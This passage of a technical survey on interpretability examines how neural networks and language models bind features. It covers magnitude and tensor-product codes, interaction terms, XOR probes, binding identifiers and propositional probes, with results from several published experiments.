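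| Size of the network's vector | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each neighbouring pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The percentages show how often the edit worked. Only the edit by scale worked on the two smallest networks, although both repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly. In these networks, the gates that admit new input closed gradually over the sequence, so the scale fell with each position. The researchers call this an onion representation because it stores the tokens in layers. Any single direction passes through several of these layers.

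The results suggest that networks use separate directions when they have room for them and magnitude when they don't. This conclusion is tentative because the edit by scale also worked well on the largest networks, whose code may fit both descriptions. In the network with 256 dimensions, edits to pairs of tokens worked far better than edits to single positions. So even on a simple copying task, the most useful units of description can be combinations of tokens.

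*Order by Scale* reports a similar code in a small attention-only transformer. The model encoded order in the relative sizes of the vectors in a weighted sum, rather than with role matrices. The researchers used a tightly controlled toy task and have not yet looked for the mechanism in large language models.

For a magnitude code, the ideal learner would return the correct 1,000 directions, with no echoes. But the same latents would be active for both orders. To read the order, we have to compare their activation values, which many analyses discard by treating latents as on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found, for a toy transformer, that trained autoencoders can preserve such information.

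### Outer products and their compressions

The outer product of $x$ and $y$, written $xy^T$, is a table that contains every entry of $x$ multiplied by every entry of $y$. It preserves order because $xy^T$ generally differs from $yx^T$. If we know $y$, we can recover $x$ by multiplying:

$$(xy^T)\,y = \|y\|^2\, x$$

Smolensky made this the basis of a general method for representing structures, which he called the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them, multiplies each filler's vector $f_i$ by its role's vector $\rho_i$, and adds up the results:

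$$T = \sum_i f_i\,\rho_i^T$$

A network does this with one "binding unit" for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. If each filler unit and role unit stands for a feature, each binding unit stands for a combination of two features. The method therefore generalizes the conjunctive coding described in the previous section to features that are patterns spread over many units.

If none of the role vectors is a weighted sum of the others, we can read out every filler exactly. For each role, there is a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other, and multiplying $T$ by this vector leaves only the filler we want. We can also multiply by the role vector itself, but this adds in the other fillers, each scaled by the dot product of its role with the one we chose. For two roles of length 1 with a dot product of 0.2, the result is the right filler plus a fifth of the wrong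 one.

With a small, fixed set of roles, the tensor product is equivalent to using role matrices, because multiplying $f$ by a fixed role vector is a linear operation on $f$. Two roles and 1,000 fillers still give 2,000 directions. The number grows to a million when the role can itself be any of the 1,000 concepts. For example, the model might multiply the vector for a colour directly by the vector for a shape, so that a red circle is $rc^T$. It can then add up objects without confusing them, since the two scenes differ by

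$$(rc^T + bs^T) - (rs^T + bc^T) = (r - b)(c - s)^T$$

This is zero only if the two colours or the two shapes have the same vector. Unlike role matrices, direct products don't need a separate role for each object.

The drawback is the size of the table. If $x$ and $y$ have 512 entries each, their outer product has 262,144, and combining it with a third vector of the same length gives about 134 million. Later methods, known as vector symbolic architectures, compress the result back to the original size. As *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) explains, this gives up exactness to keep memory fixed. Many of these methods can still recover $x$ exactly from a single pair, but when the vector stores several pairs, the other pairs add noise.

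The best-known compression is the one Plate proposed, circular convolution. It adds up the diagonals of the table, wrapping around at the edges:

$$t_j = \sum_{k} x_k\, y_{j-k}$$

If the vectors have three entries, numbered from zero, the first entry of $t$ is $t_0 = x_0y_0 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1$. A similar operation, circular correlation, recovers a noisy version of $x$ from $t$ and $y$. This works if the vectors' entries are random and independent, with mean zero and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of entries. The noise shrinks as $n$ grows.

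A system that uses this method also needs a "clean-up memory", which compares the noisy result with every known vector and returns the closest. The stored pairs keep enough detail for the system to recognise their parts but not to reconstruct them accurately. Plate calculates that three pairs chosen from 1,024 items contain slightly less than 60 bits of information, and that a vector with 512 entries can easily store them.

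Circular convolution gives the same result for $x$ and $y$ as for $y$ and $x$, so it also loses their order unless each vector is first given a role. Even with roles, Plate notes, the agent of the object can be indistinguishable from the object of the agent in nested sentences of the same kind. Some variants avoid this. A simpler method multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the table's main diagonal, as *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) points out.

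If $\pi$ stands for a linear compression of this kind, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the concepts in $x$ and $y$, the resulting vector is

$$\pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^T)$$

The sum now has a direction for every pair of concepts, up to $m^2$, or 1,000,000. Circular convolution would give about half as many, since both orders of a pair share a direction. In either case, an ideal learner with enough data would correctly return a dictionary of only composite latents.

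A real learner would have too few examples of each pair. If each concept appears in $x$ or $y$ once in 1,000 activations, a particular pair appears once in a million. A sample of ten million activations would have about 10,000 examples of a concept in a given role, but only about ten of a given pair. Wattenberg and Viégas give "inspiring architecture" as an example of a combination that might be too rare to get a latent, though each concept is common enough separately. They use the term "dark matter" for information that the model holds but the dictionary doesn't expose.

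The more common pairs would appear as narrow versions of a broader concept. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that one well-known dictionary had a latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. The autoencoder may have merged two directions, as Till suggested for the latents for "the" in mathematical prose, so this isn't good evidence of products. Regular structure across the dictionary would be more specific to products. A million directions that came from two lists of 1,000 vectors would have that structure, and a method that could factor them would recover the original concepts.

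It isn't clear that trained networks bind with products at all. Wattenberg and Viégas note that these methods don't map onto deep learning architectures as obviously as sums do. They cite largely negative results from a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but also some signs of tensor-like structure in recurrent networks.

### The interaction term

The number of composite latents in a dictionary can't tell us which of these codes a model uses, because composites also appear when the model only adds. A better approach is to compare the model's own vectors for different combinations. Let $h(\cdot)$ be the model's vector for a single object, averaged over many sentences that differ in other ways. We can define the interaction term for two colours and two shapes as

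$$\Delta = h(\text{red circle}) - h(\text{red square}) - h(\text{blue circle}) + h(\text{blue square})$$

In an additive code, $\Delta = (r + c) - (r + s) - (b + c) + (b + s) = 0$. The colours, the shapes and anything else that all four vectors share cancel. $\Delta$ is also zero for role matrices and for magnitude codes when each attribute always has the same role, since both add transformed or rescaled parts. For the outer product, $\Delta = \pi\big((r - b)(c - s)^T\big)$, which generally isn't zero. A model represents a conjunction explicitly, in the sense used here, if $\Delta$ is not zero and contains more than the directions for the individual properties.

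Smolensky observed that if the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the vectors for the strings "ax", "bx", "ay" and "by" cannot be linearly independent, however the bindings are represented. Together, "ax" and "by" contain the same four bindings as "ay" and "bx", so the vectors for each pair have the same sum. The interaction term for these strings is therefore always zero.

The definition also connects conjunctions with the binding problem. If we rearrange it, we get

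$$\Delta = \big[h(\text{red circle}) + h(\text{blue square})\big] - \big[h(\text{red square}) + h(\text{blue circle})\big]$$

This is the difference between the two scenes from the previous section, if the model represents a scene by adding up its objects. Such a model can tell the scenes apart only if the interaction term is not zero or if it treats the objects differently before adding them, for example by giving each its own role matrix or strength.

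Suppose the vectors have five entries. The first four represent red, blue, circle and square, and the fifth represents a conjunctive feature that is present only in red circles, with a strength of 0.8.

| Object | Additive code | With a conjunctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) |
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
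| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Interaction term | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8) |

The interaction term gives the direction and strength of the extra feature, but it doesn't show which object the feature belongs to, since a feature of 0.8 for blue squares would give the same result. The best additive code for the four vectors has an error of magnitude 0.2 for every object, a quarter of the interaction term. The error is positive for the red circle and the blue square and negative for the other two.

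More colours and shapes resolve this. With the five colours and three shapes used earlier, a feature present only in red circles would leave an error of about 0.53 times its strength for red circles. The error for every other object would be at most half as large, so red circles would be easy to identify as the exception.

Klindt and colleagues reported an example where the interaction term seems to be small. They started with their image model's vector for an elephant, added the vector for a pink ball and subtracted the vector for a ball. The result was close to the vector for a pink elephant, which suggests that "pink" had roughly the same direction for both objects. But they describe this as a local example, and two vectors can point in nearly the same direction even when a small conjunctive feature separates them.

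Rescaling can produce a non-zero interaction term even without a conjunctive feature. Transformers rescale their vectors before each layer uses them, and if the vector for a red circle is longer than the others, rescaling shrinks it more. Say the additive vector above becomes (0.9, 0, 0.9, 0, 0) while the rest stay the same. The interaction term is then (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0, 0), which only weakens the red and circle components and adds no new direction for the combination. We therefore need to check the interaction term's direction as well as its size.

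### Why a successful probe is not enough

It might seem easier to train a linear probe to detect red circles and see if it works. This can't settle the question, because such a probe can also succeed on a purely additive code. Suppose the probe adds up the entries for red and circle:

| Object | Score (red + circle) | Red AND circle | Exactly one of red and circle (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | Yes | No |
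| Red square | 1 | No | Yes |
| Blue circle | 1 | No | Yes |
| Blue square | 0 | No | No |

With a threshold of 1.5, the probe identifies red circles perfectly, although the model has no feature for them. The probe itself combines the two properties, as the later neuron did with Thorpe's semi-local code.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, because each latent also applies a threshold to a weighted sum. A latent with weights of 1 for red and circle and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.5 for red circles and zero for the other three objects. So a latent that fires for every red circle and nothing else is not evidence of a conjunctive feature.

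The exclusive or (XOR) is different. It is true when exactly one of the two properties is present, so here a probe must pick out red squares and blue circles. Let $p(h) = w \cdot h + k$ be the score of any linear probe. In an additive code, the scores have to satisfy

$$p(\text{red circle}) + p(\text{blue square}) = p(\text{red square}) + p(\text{blue circle})$$

To compute XOR, a linear probe would need both scores on the right to be above the threshold and neither on the left. The equal sums make this impossible, as they did for Thorpe's semi-local code. The probe can therefore classify at most three of the four objects correctly, or 75 per cent if they are equally common.

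The conjunctive feature from the earlier example makes the task possible. The probe can add the red and circle entries and subtract 2.5 times the last entry, which gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 separates these correctly. If a probe succeeds at XOR, then, the code isn't purely additive.

### Tests that can show a conjunctive feature

We need controls before we can draw this conclusion from an XOR probe on a real model. A probe has one weight for each dimension, so with too few training examples it can fit almost any set of labels. Researchers should test it on sentences with wording that wasn't in the training data, and check that an equally large probe fails on randomly assigned labels.

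Rescaling can also make XOR readable. In the example with a slightly shrunken red circle, the entries of the red circle's vector add up to 1.8, while those of each other vector add up to 2. A probe that sums the red entry, the circle entry and five times this total gives 10.8 for the red circle, 11 for the red square and the blue circle, and 10 for the blue square. A threshold of 10.9 separates the red square and the blue circle from the other two, but the margin is so small that a little noise would ruin it.

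Networks may also mix properties by accident. Even in an untrained network, if a neuron receives input from both red and circle, its response to both together can exceed the sum of its responses to each. To count as evidence of binding, an XOR probe should therefore do better on colour and shape than on pairs of properties the model has no reason to combine, such as an object's colour and the sentence's length. This comparison matters because, according to a report that Wattenberg and Viégas cite, language models seem to represent XORs of arbitrary features.

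Even with all these controls, a probe only shows that the information is present. To find out if the model uses it, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Replacing the whole vector for a red circle with the vector for a blue square wouldn't help, because this changes the colour, the shape and any conjunctive feature at once. They need to change the interaction term alone. One way is to replace the vector for a red circle with its additive prediction from the other three:

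$$h(\text{red square}) + h(\text{blue circle}) - h(\text{blue square})$$

In the numerical example, removing the interaction term gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which still encodes red and circle but lacks the extra 0.8. Suppose the model has learned a fact that applies only to red circles. If it can no longer recall this fact after the change, but still answers questions about the object's colour and shape, it was probably using the conjunctive feature. Researchers can also add the interaction term back to see if the fact returns. Removing a random vector of the same length should have little effect.

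If removing the interaction term changes nothing, the model may not use it. But the model may have copied the combination to another token before the edit, or it may compute the combination again in a later layer. A vector can also contain information that a particular kind of edit fails to change. In the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, edits to linear subspaces had no effect on the stored tokens, even though the vector contained them.

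## Binding identifiers in language models

The codes in the previous section put each pair into one vector. A transformer could instead attach matching tags to an entity and its attribute, leave each at its own token, and compare the tags when answering a question. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that large enough models in the open LLaMA and Pythia families do roughly this.

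### The claimed mechanism

In the main task, a prompt says "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asks which city one of them lives in. The model should answer Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob. It can use what it learned in training to get from France to Paris, but it can't have learned which person goes with which country, because the names and countries are chosen at random. It must store those pairs in its activations as it reads the prompt.

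Feng and Steinhardt call the names entities and the countries attributes, and number the pairs from zero. They propose that the model works in four steps:

1. For each pair, it creates a binding identifier $k$ that doesn't depend on who the person is or which country it is.
2. At the name's token, it stores the name and $k$.
3. At the country's token, it stores the country and the same $k$.
4. When a question mentions a name, it finds the country whose identifier matches.

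They further propose that the model stores two things at one token by adding their vectors. If $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the activation for entity $e$ with identifier $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the activation for attribute $a$, then

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

$f_E(e)$ represents the name and $f_A(a)$ represents the country, while $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the vectors for identifier $k$. These two vectors can differ as long as the model can match them.

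### Replacing and moving activations

Feng and Steinhardt tested this with interchange interventions, mostly on LLaMA-30b. They ran the model on two prompts with different people and countries, then copied one token's activations at every layer from one prompt into the other. They left later tokens' activations unchanged because they wanted to know what each token stores, not how the model computes the next ones.

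Suppose the other prompt begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. When the activation for "Italy" replaces the one for "France", the model should answer a question about Alice with Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. The model's probabilities changed as predicted. When the researchers replaced the activations for both the name and the country, the model linked the new name to the new country and gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old name. They call this property factorizability.

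The activation for "Italy" came from a prompt in which Italy was Carol's country, yet it worked just as well for Alice. If the model had stored "Carol–Italy" as a unit in that activation, and had used this unit to answer, the swap should have failed. The proposed explanation is that both countries came from the first pair in their prompts and so had the same identifier.

The positions of names and countries in the text seem to have little effect on how the model pairs them. The models tested use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position whenever attention compares it with another token, instead of storing it in the residual stream. The researchers could therefore change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. They gradually moved the two names past each other until the names had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If position determined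 the pairs, each swap should have reversed the model's answers, but the answers hardly changed.

Countries that moved later in the text became somewhat more probable, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens and correct for it by subtracting the median score of the countries in each slot before finding the highest-scoring country.

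This experiment shows that the model doesn't look up positions when it answers, but not what the identifiers are made of. If the activation for "France" already contains something like "first in the list", that information moves with the activation.

### Shifting the identifiers

A more direct test changes only the identifier. To do this, Feng and Steinhardt needed the vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, but they could measure only differences between them. If we add a constant vector to every $f_A(a)$ and subtract it from every $b_A(k)$, all the sums stay the same, so no experiment on the sums can separate the two parts completely. The difference between two identifiers avoids this problem:

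$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

They estimated it by averaging the activations for the second country in each of 500 sampled prompts and subtracting the average for the first country. The countries are random, so the effects of particular countries cancel out.

Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange their identifiers. Alice still has identifier 0, which now matches Thailand's, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Exchanging the names' identifiers instead should have the same effect, and doing both should restore the original pairs.

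| Identifiers exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The table counts an answer as correct if it fits the original prompt. A model that had lost track of the pairs would guess right half the time. An accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's country, as the formulas predict. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

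These results support additivity as well as the existence of identifiers, since the same averaged vector worked for prompts with many different names and countries. An interaction between country and identifier too small to change the answers could still exist.

LLaMA-65b could also use the edited pairs in a task that took more steps of reasoning. The prompt gave the country where each of two people lived, then a favourite colour for the resident of each of several cities, and ended with a question about one person's colour. To answer, the model had to get from the person to the country, then to its capital, then to the colour. It was right 73 per cent of the time about the first person and 79 per cent about the second. Exchanging identifiers on one side of the pairs reduced these figures to between 24 and 28 per cent, and exchanging them on both sides raised them again to 71 and 77 per cent.

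Feng and Steinhardt also tested sentences with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming". Exchanging identifiers again reversed the answers almost perfectly. But in each test one term was the same in both sentences (here Italy), so the model only had to match the other two. Four sentences in which Carol and Samuel each appear with both Italy and Japan would be harder to keep track of, because neither the name nor the country alone would be enough to find the hobby.

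### A space of identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt conclude that identifiers occupy a continuous "binding subspace" rather than forming a short list of special vectors, and that the distance between two identifiers determines how easily the model can tell them apart. In LLaMA-13b, they gave both entity-attribute pairs the same identifier, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair, made by mixing the measured differences between the identifiers of three pairs. Accuracy stayed at chance when the two new vectors were close together, but the model answered reliably when they were far enough apart, even if neither was close to an identifier it would normally use. Some of the mixtures that worked had negative coefficients.

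Feng and Steinhardt also tested prompts with three pairs across model sizes and tasks. Exchanging identifiers worked on most tasks, and it worked better in larger models. They take this as a sign that representations can become more structured, and easier to interpret, as models grow. Part of the trend may simply reflect that small models are worse at the tasks, since an edit can't redirect answers that were already unreliable.

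If an identifier contains no information about people or countries, an identifier from a different task should work too. The researchers erased the identifiers in prompts from the capitals task that had three pairs, then added the differences they had measured on other tasks.

| Where the identifiers came from | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Prompts that list all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
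| People and the fruits they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Nothing added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Guessing would give 0.33. A vector that pairs a colour with a shape can therefore also pair a person with a country, which suggests that it doesn't describe the things it pairs. The transfer isn't perfect, so the identifiers may still contain something specific to each task. Biographies are a special case because the attribute is a whole sentence, and the method was designed for single-token attributes.

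### No vector for "Alice–France"

On this account, the model represents the pair "Alice–France" only by the match between the identifiers at the two tokens. It has no vector that stands for the pair.

Keeping the tokens separate is essential. Suppose we added up all four activations:

$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1) + f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$$

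The total would be the same if France had identifier 1 and Thailand had identifier 0, so additive tags would fail in a single vector, just as a plain sum does. They work here because each tag shares a vector with only one name or country.

We can also apply the interaction term from the previous section. Take the activation at a country's token and vary both the country and the person it belongs to, with the pair always first in the prompt:

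$$\Delta = h(\text{France, Alice}) - h(\text{France, Carol}) - h(\text{Italy, Alice}) + h(\text{Italy, Carol})$$

If the formulas are right, the activation for France is $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$ whoever the person is, so $\Delta$ is zero. The interventions show this only for the part of the activation that affects the answer. Attention could also copy "Alice" to the token "France" without the model using it to answer this question, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct the whole activation would have to account for that copy.

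*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives some independent support from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts described seven boxes and operations that changed their contents. Probes on the final token's vector could not consistently recover the state of all the boxes, as one would expect if the model leaves this information spread across the text. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, though, since the vector may hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

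### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt found one task that didn't fit the binding-identifier account, a multiple-choice question about whether a film review was positive or negative. The options came before the review, so the model had to store them before processing it. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

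The options were "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" in one prompt, and "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" in another. The researchers copied activations from the second prompt into the first, starting from the end of each line and copying more of it each time. The model answered with the original labels when nothing was copied, and nearly always with the second prompt's labels when whole lines were copied.

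Feng and Steinhardt could switch the answers almost completely by copying only the activations for "ative", the end of "Negative", and for the whitespace after it. The text at those tokens was identical in both prompts. If the model had relied on binding identifiers, copying these activations should have changed nothing, because in both prompts they would encode the option "Negative" and the identifier for the first line. The activations must have differed in something else, probably the label. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model had attached the label directly to the option and no longer needed the activations at the label itself.

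This brings the two halves of a pair together in one place, but it doesn't prove that the model has a conjunctive feature for "Negative, labelled A". The activation could be a sum of two parts, one for "Negative" and one for "the label on this line is A". The second part would be an echo feature of the kind Wattenberg and Viégas predicted, and it could be the same for every option. This experiment can't distinguish the two possibilities because it copies whole activations, but measuring the interaction term could. The two prompts already contain all four combinations of option and label, although researchers would also need to reverse the order of the lines to separate the effect of the label from the effect of its position.

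The evidence for direct binding comes from one task on one model, so it is hard to say how common direct binding is. It may depend on the format, the fine-tuning, or both.

### Reading the pairs with propositional probes

If the mechanism is real, reading the identifiers should be enough to list the facts in a prompt, without querying the model for them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes to do this for Tulu-2-13b, another instruction-tuned model. Each prompt describes two people by name, country, occupation and favourite food, so the probes should return six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

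The method starts with a linear probe for each kind of information, which decides whether a token stands for one of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods or 14 occupations, or for none of them. Together, the four probes cover 131 values. A separate probe for every proposition that pairs a name with one of the 71 other values would require 60 × 71, or 4,260 probes. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, the binding structure makes it possible to extend probes for concepts to propositions. A factored dictionary is smaller than a composite one for the same reason, but representing the values separately is enough only if there is some other way to tell which ones belong together.

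For this, Feng and colleagues looked for a matrix $H$ that scores how well two identifiers match, so that

$$b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$$

is large only when $k = k'$. They began with a prompt about two people and erased the identifiers by moving each pair of them to its midpoint. The model could then only guess between the two countries, so the average probability of the right answer was 0.5. Next, they added a vector $x$ to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same to the countries with a vector $y$. If $x$ and $y$ work as matching identifiers, the probability $F(x,y)$ of the right answer rises. For small vectors it is approximately

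$$F(x,y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^\top H\, y$$

and we can obtain $H$ by differentiating $F$ once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $y$.

This formula multiplies the entries of one vector by those of another, much like Smolensky's tensor products. A tensor product code stores the products in advance, but here the model only needs to compute them when it compares two tokens. An attention head is well suited to this because the dot product of a query and a key has the same form. Feng and Steinhardt had already speculated that some heads compare identifiers.

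The 50 most important directions of $H$, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough to capture the identifiers. When the researchers swapped only this part of two names' activations in prompts with three people, the model swapped those two people's countries. This worked for every choice of two people, even though $H$ came from prompts with only two people. Random subspaces of any size failed to swap the name-country pairings without also swapping the names themselves.

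To read propositions from the activations, Feng and colleagues assigned each country, food and occupation to the name whose activation it matched best within these 50 directions. They compared this method with asking the model about each fact. The table gives the share of prompts for which all six propositions were right, and the average overlap between the returned and true propositions (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

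| Prompt | All right: probes | All right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories in English | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The same stories in Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, with a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

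With a random subspace in place of the binding subspace, the reader never got all six propositions right, even on template sentences, and the overlap fell to 0.33. Random pairing would give about the same overlap. If three of the reader's six propositions are right, its set and the correct set share three of the nine propositions that appear in either.

The researchers trained the probes only on template sentences, so the results on stories are encouraging. Many of the errors on Spanish stories probably had little to do with binding, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent of those stories. The last two rows suggest that a model's activations can contain the right pairs even when its answers are wrong. But the model's biases still affect binding to some extent. In prompts that stated people's genders and occupations, the probes were more accurate when these fitted stereotypes,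 though the difference was smaller than in the model's own answers.

The reader worked less well with three people. The second and third people looked much alike within the 50 directions, although exchanging them had worked. The subspace may therefore include directions unrelated to binding, or miss some that are related to it.

### Identifiers as places in a list

In most of these prompts, the first name goes with the first country and the second name with the second country, so an identifier might encode only "first" or "second". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this order information in prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, beginning, for example, with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". The prompt ends with "Box Z contains the", and the model should continue with "coffee".

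Dai and colleagues collected the activations of the box's name in that last phrase and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations were arranged along one direction by the box's place in the list. They call this place the ordering identifier.

They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. In this example, a third step gave "map" again instead of "coat", the fourth object, and three more steps gave the remaining objects in order. Dai and colleagues say the answer repeated because each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step may fall short of the next range or skip one. On average, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps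 that matched its place. They found similar results in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on code.

To separate a box's order in the list from its position in the text, Dai and colleagues put phrases of different lengths before the list, which changed the boxes' positions but not their order. The values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with position. In another test, they inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first box, and the same steps still led to the same objects. If the steps had changed the box's apparent position, the first step should have landed among the interjections.

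One of their experiments challenges the claim that identifiers are abstract markers of a relationship. They rewrote the lists to mention objects and boxes in turn, with nothing inside anything else. For example, an apple and Box E were in different places. The values for objects and boxes at the same position in the list were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly represents order, whether or not anything needs binding.

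How much this undermines the original account depends on what "abstract" means. Feng and Steinhardt required only that an identifier be independent of the particular name and country, and they number the pairs in order in their own description. "First in the list" meets that requirement. But if the identifier is only a position in a list, the model is matching names to countries by order rather than by who lives where, and its answers will be right only when the two orders agree.

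Feng and colleagues tested this by giving the countries in the reverse order of the people. Their prompts introduced Alice and Bob, then said that "the latter" lived in Germany and "the former" in France. Pairing by order would get none right, and pairing each country with a random name would get 25 per cent right. The probes got 44 per cent right. In 78 per cent of the failures, they assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring one country per person raised accuracy to 76 per cent. The subspace thus seems to contain both order and the actual relationship, with order sometimes strong enough to cause mistakes.

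The model itself had trouble with some reversed orders. After "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person. In other prompts it seemed to follow the meaning. When "the latter" came before "the former", each phrase's identifier was similar to that of the person it referred to, not the person in the same position in the list. Feng and colleagues show this for individual prompts, which illustrate the behavior more than they measure how often it occurs.

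The two groups also studied different parts of the process. Feng and Steinhardt edited names and countries in the original sentences, whereas Dai and colleagues edited the box's name where it reappeared at the end. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't explain how the model first encodes order in the list, or how order and binding identifiers interact. Feng and colleagues outline a circuit, based on earlier work by Prakash and colleagues, that could connect the two. In this circuit, the model retrieves the identifier of the person in the question at around layer 15 of 40, then uses it to find the matching attribute at around layer 30. Edits to the box's name might change the identifier the model uses in this search.

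### Identifiers for several relations

A place in a list isn't enough to identify an attribute when each person has several of the same kind. For example, in a text that says where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now, two cities belong to Jose. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended the earlier work to such texts, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both models are newer than those in the 2023 study but far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

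The people and the relations were each numbered in the order the text introduced them, so Jose's current city had the numbers (2, 2). A linear method could predict both numbers almost perfectly from the activation of the city's token, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the top two directions, the cities' activations formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

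To test whether the model used the grid, the researchers gave it an example pairing Sean with Perm, where he lives now, and asked what goes with Jose. The model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". When they changed the relation number at "Perm", the model became more likely to answer with Jose's city for the next relation. When they moved the activation for "Berlin", Jose's current city, around the plane, Berlin's score was highest in its own cell of the grid and fell smoothly outside it. Adding vectors from this plane to the activations reduced accuracy sharply, while adding vectors in random directions had little effect.

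Each cell stands for a combination of a person and a relation, but a model need not represent it as a conjunction. A grid of three people and four relations has twelve cells, and a model could represent all of them by adding one direction for the person's number to another for the relation's number. The combination would matter only when the model looks for the city that matches both numbers. This is close to an additive code, although being able to read both numbers doesn't rule out a further interaction term or show that a sparse dictionary would find these directions.

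The 2026 results make the identifiers look less purely numerical. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, had similar values in the subspace, so the values carry some information about what the relation is. The grid stayed largely intact when a text kept the order in which it first introduced the relations but shuffled the order of later people's attributes. Models also seem to retrieve attributes in lexical and reflexive ways that do not depend on order.

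A single projection didn't work equally well for all subjects, from cities to occupations. It fitted better once Dai and colleagues shifted the activations for one subject by their average difference from those for another. They conclude that the subspace is in different places for different subjects but keeps the same structure. Because they computed a separate shift for each cell of the grid, the method guarantees some of the improvement. For now, the transfer from coloured shapes to capitals in the 2023 study is better evidence that different tasks share identifiers.

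## How models retrieve bound entities when there are many

Most of the prompts in the previous section had two or three pairs, few enough for a model to find an answer by its position in the list. In longer lists, position alone becomes unreliable, especially in the middle. Models then also copy information about one entity to the token of another, so the same vector holds information about both. This raises the question of whether that vector contains a conjunction.

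### Seven boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to recall what is in a box. Each prompt lists seven objects and their boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with a phrase like "Box F contains the". To find the heads, they replaced the signal between two parts of the model with the signal from a prompt about random objects and boxes. They counted the connection as important if this made the right answer much less probable.

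A search backwards from the output found 90 attention heads, of which 72 remained after removing those that contributed almost nothing. With the outputs of the heads outside this set fixed at their averages, the model was right 66 per cent of the time, the same as with all its heads. Guessing one of the seven objects at random would be right 14 per cent of the time.

The model retrieves the entity using four groups of attention heads. The first group gathers information about the phrase "the apple is in Box F" at the label "F". The second carries it to the "F" in the question, and the third moves it from there to the last token. The fourth uses it to find the token "apple" and copy the word to the output.

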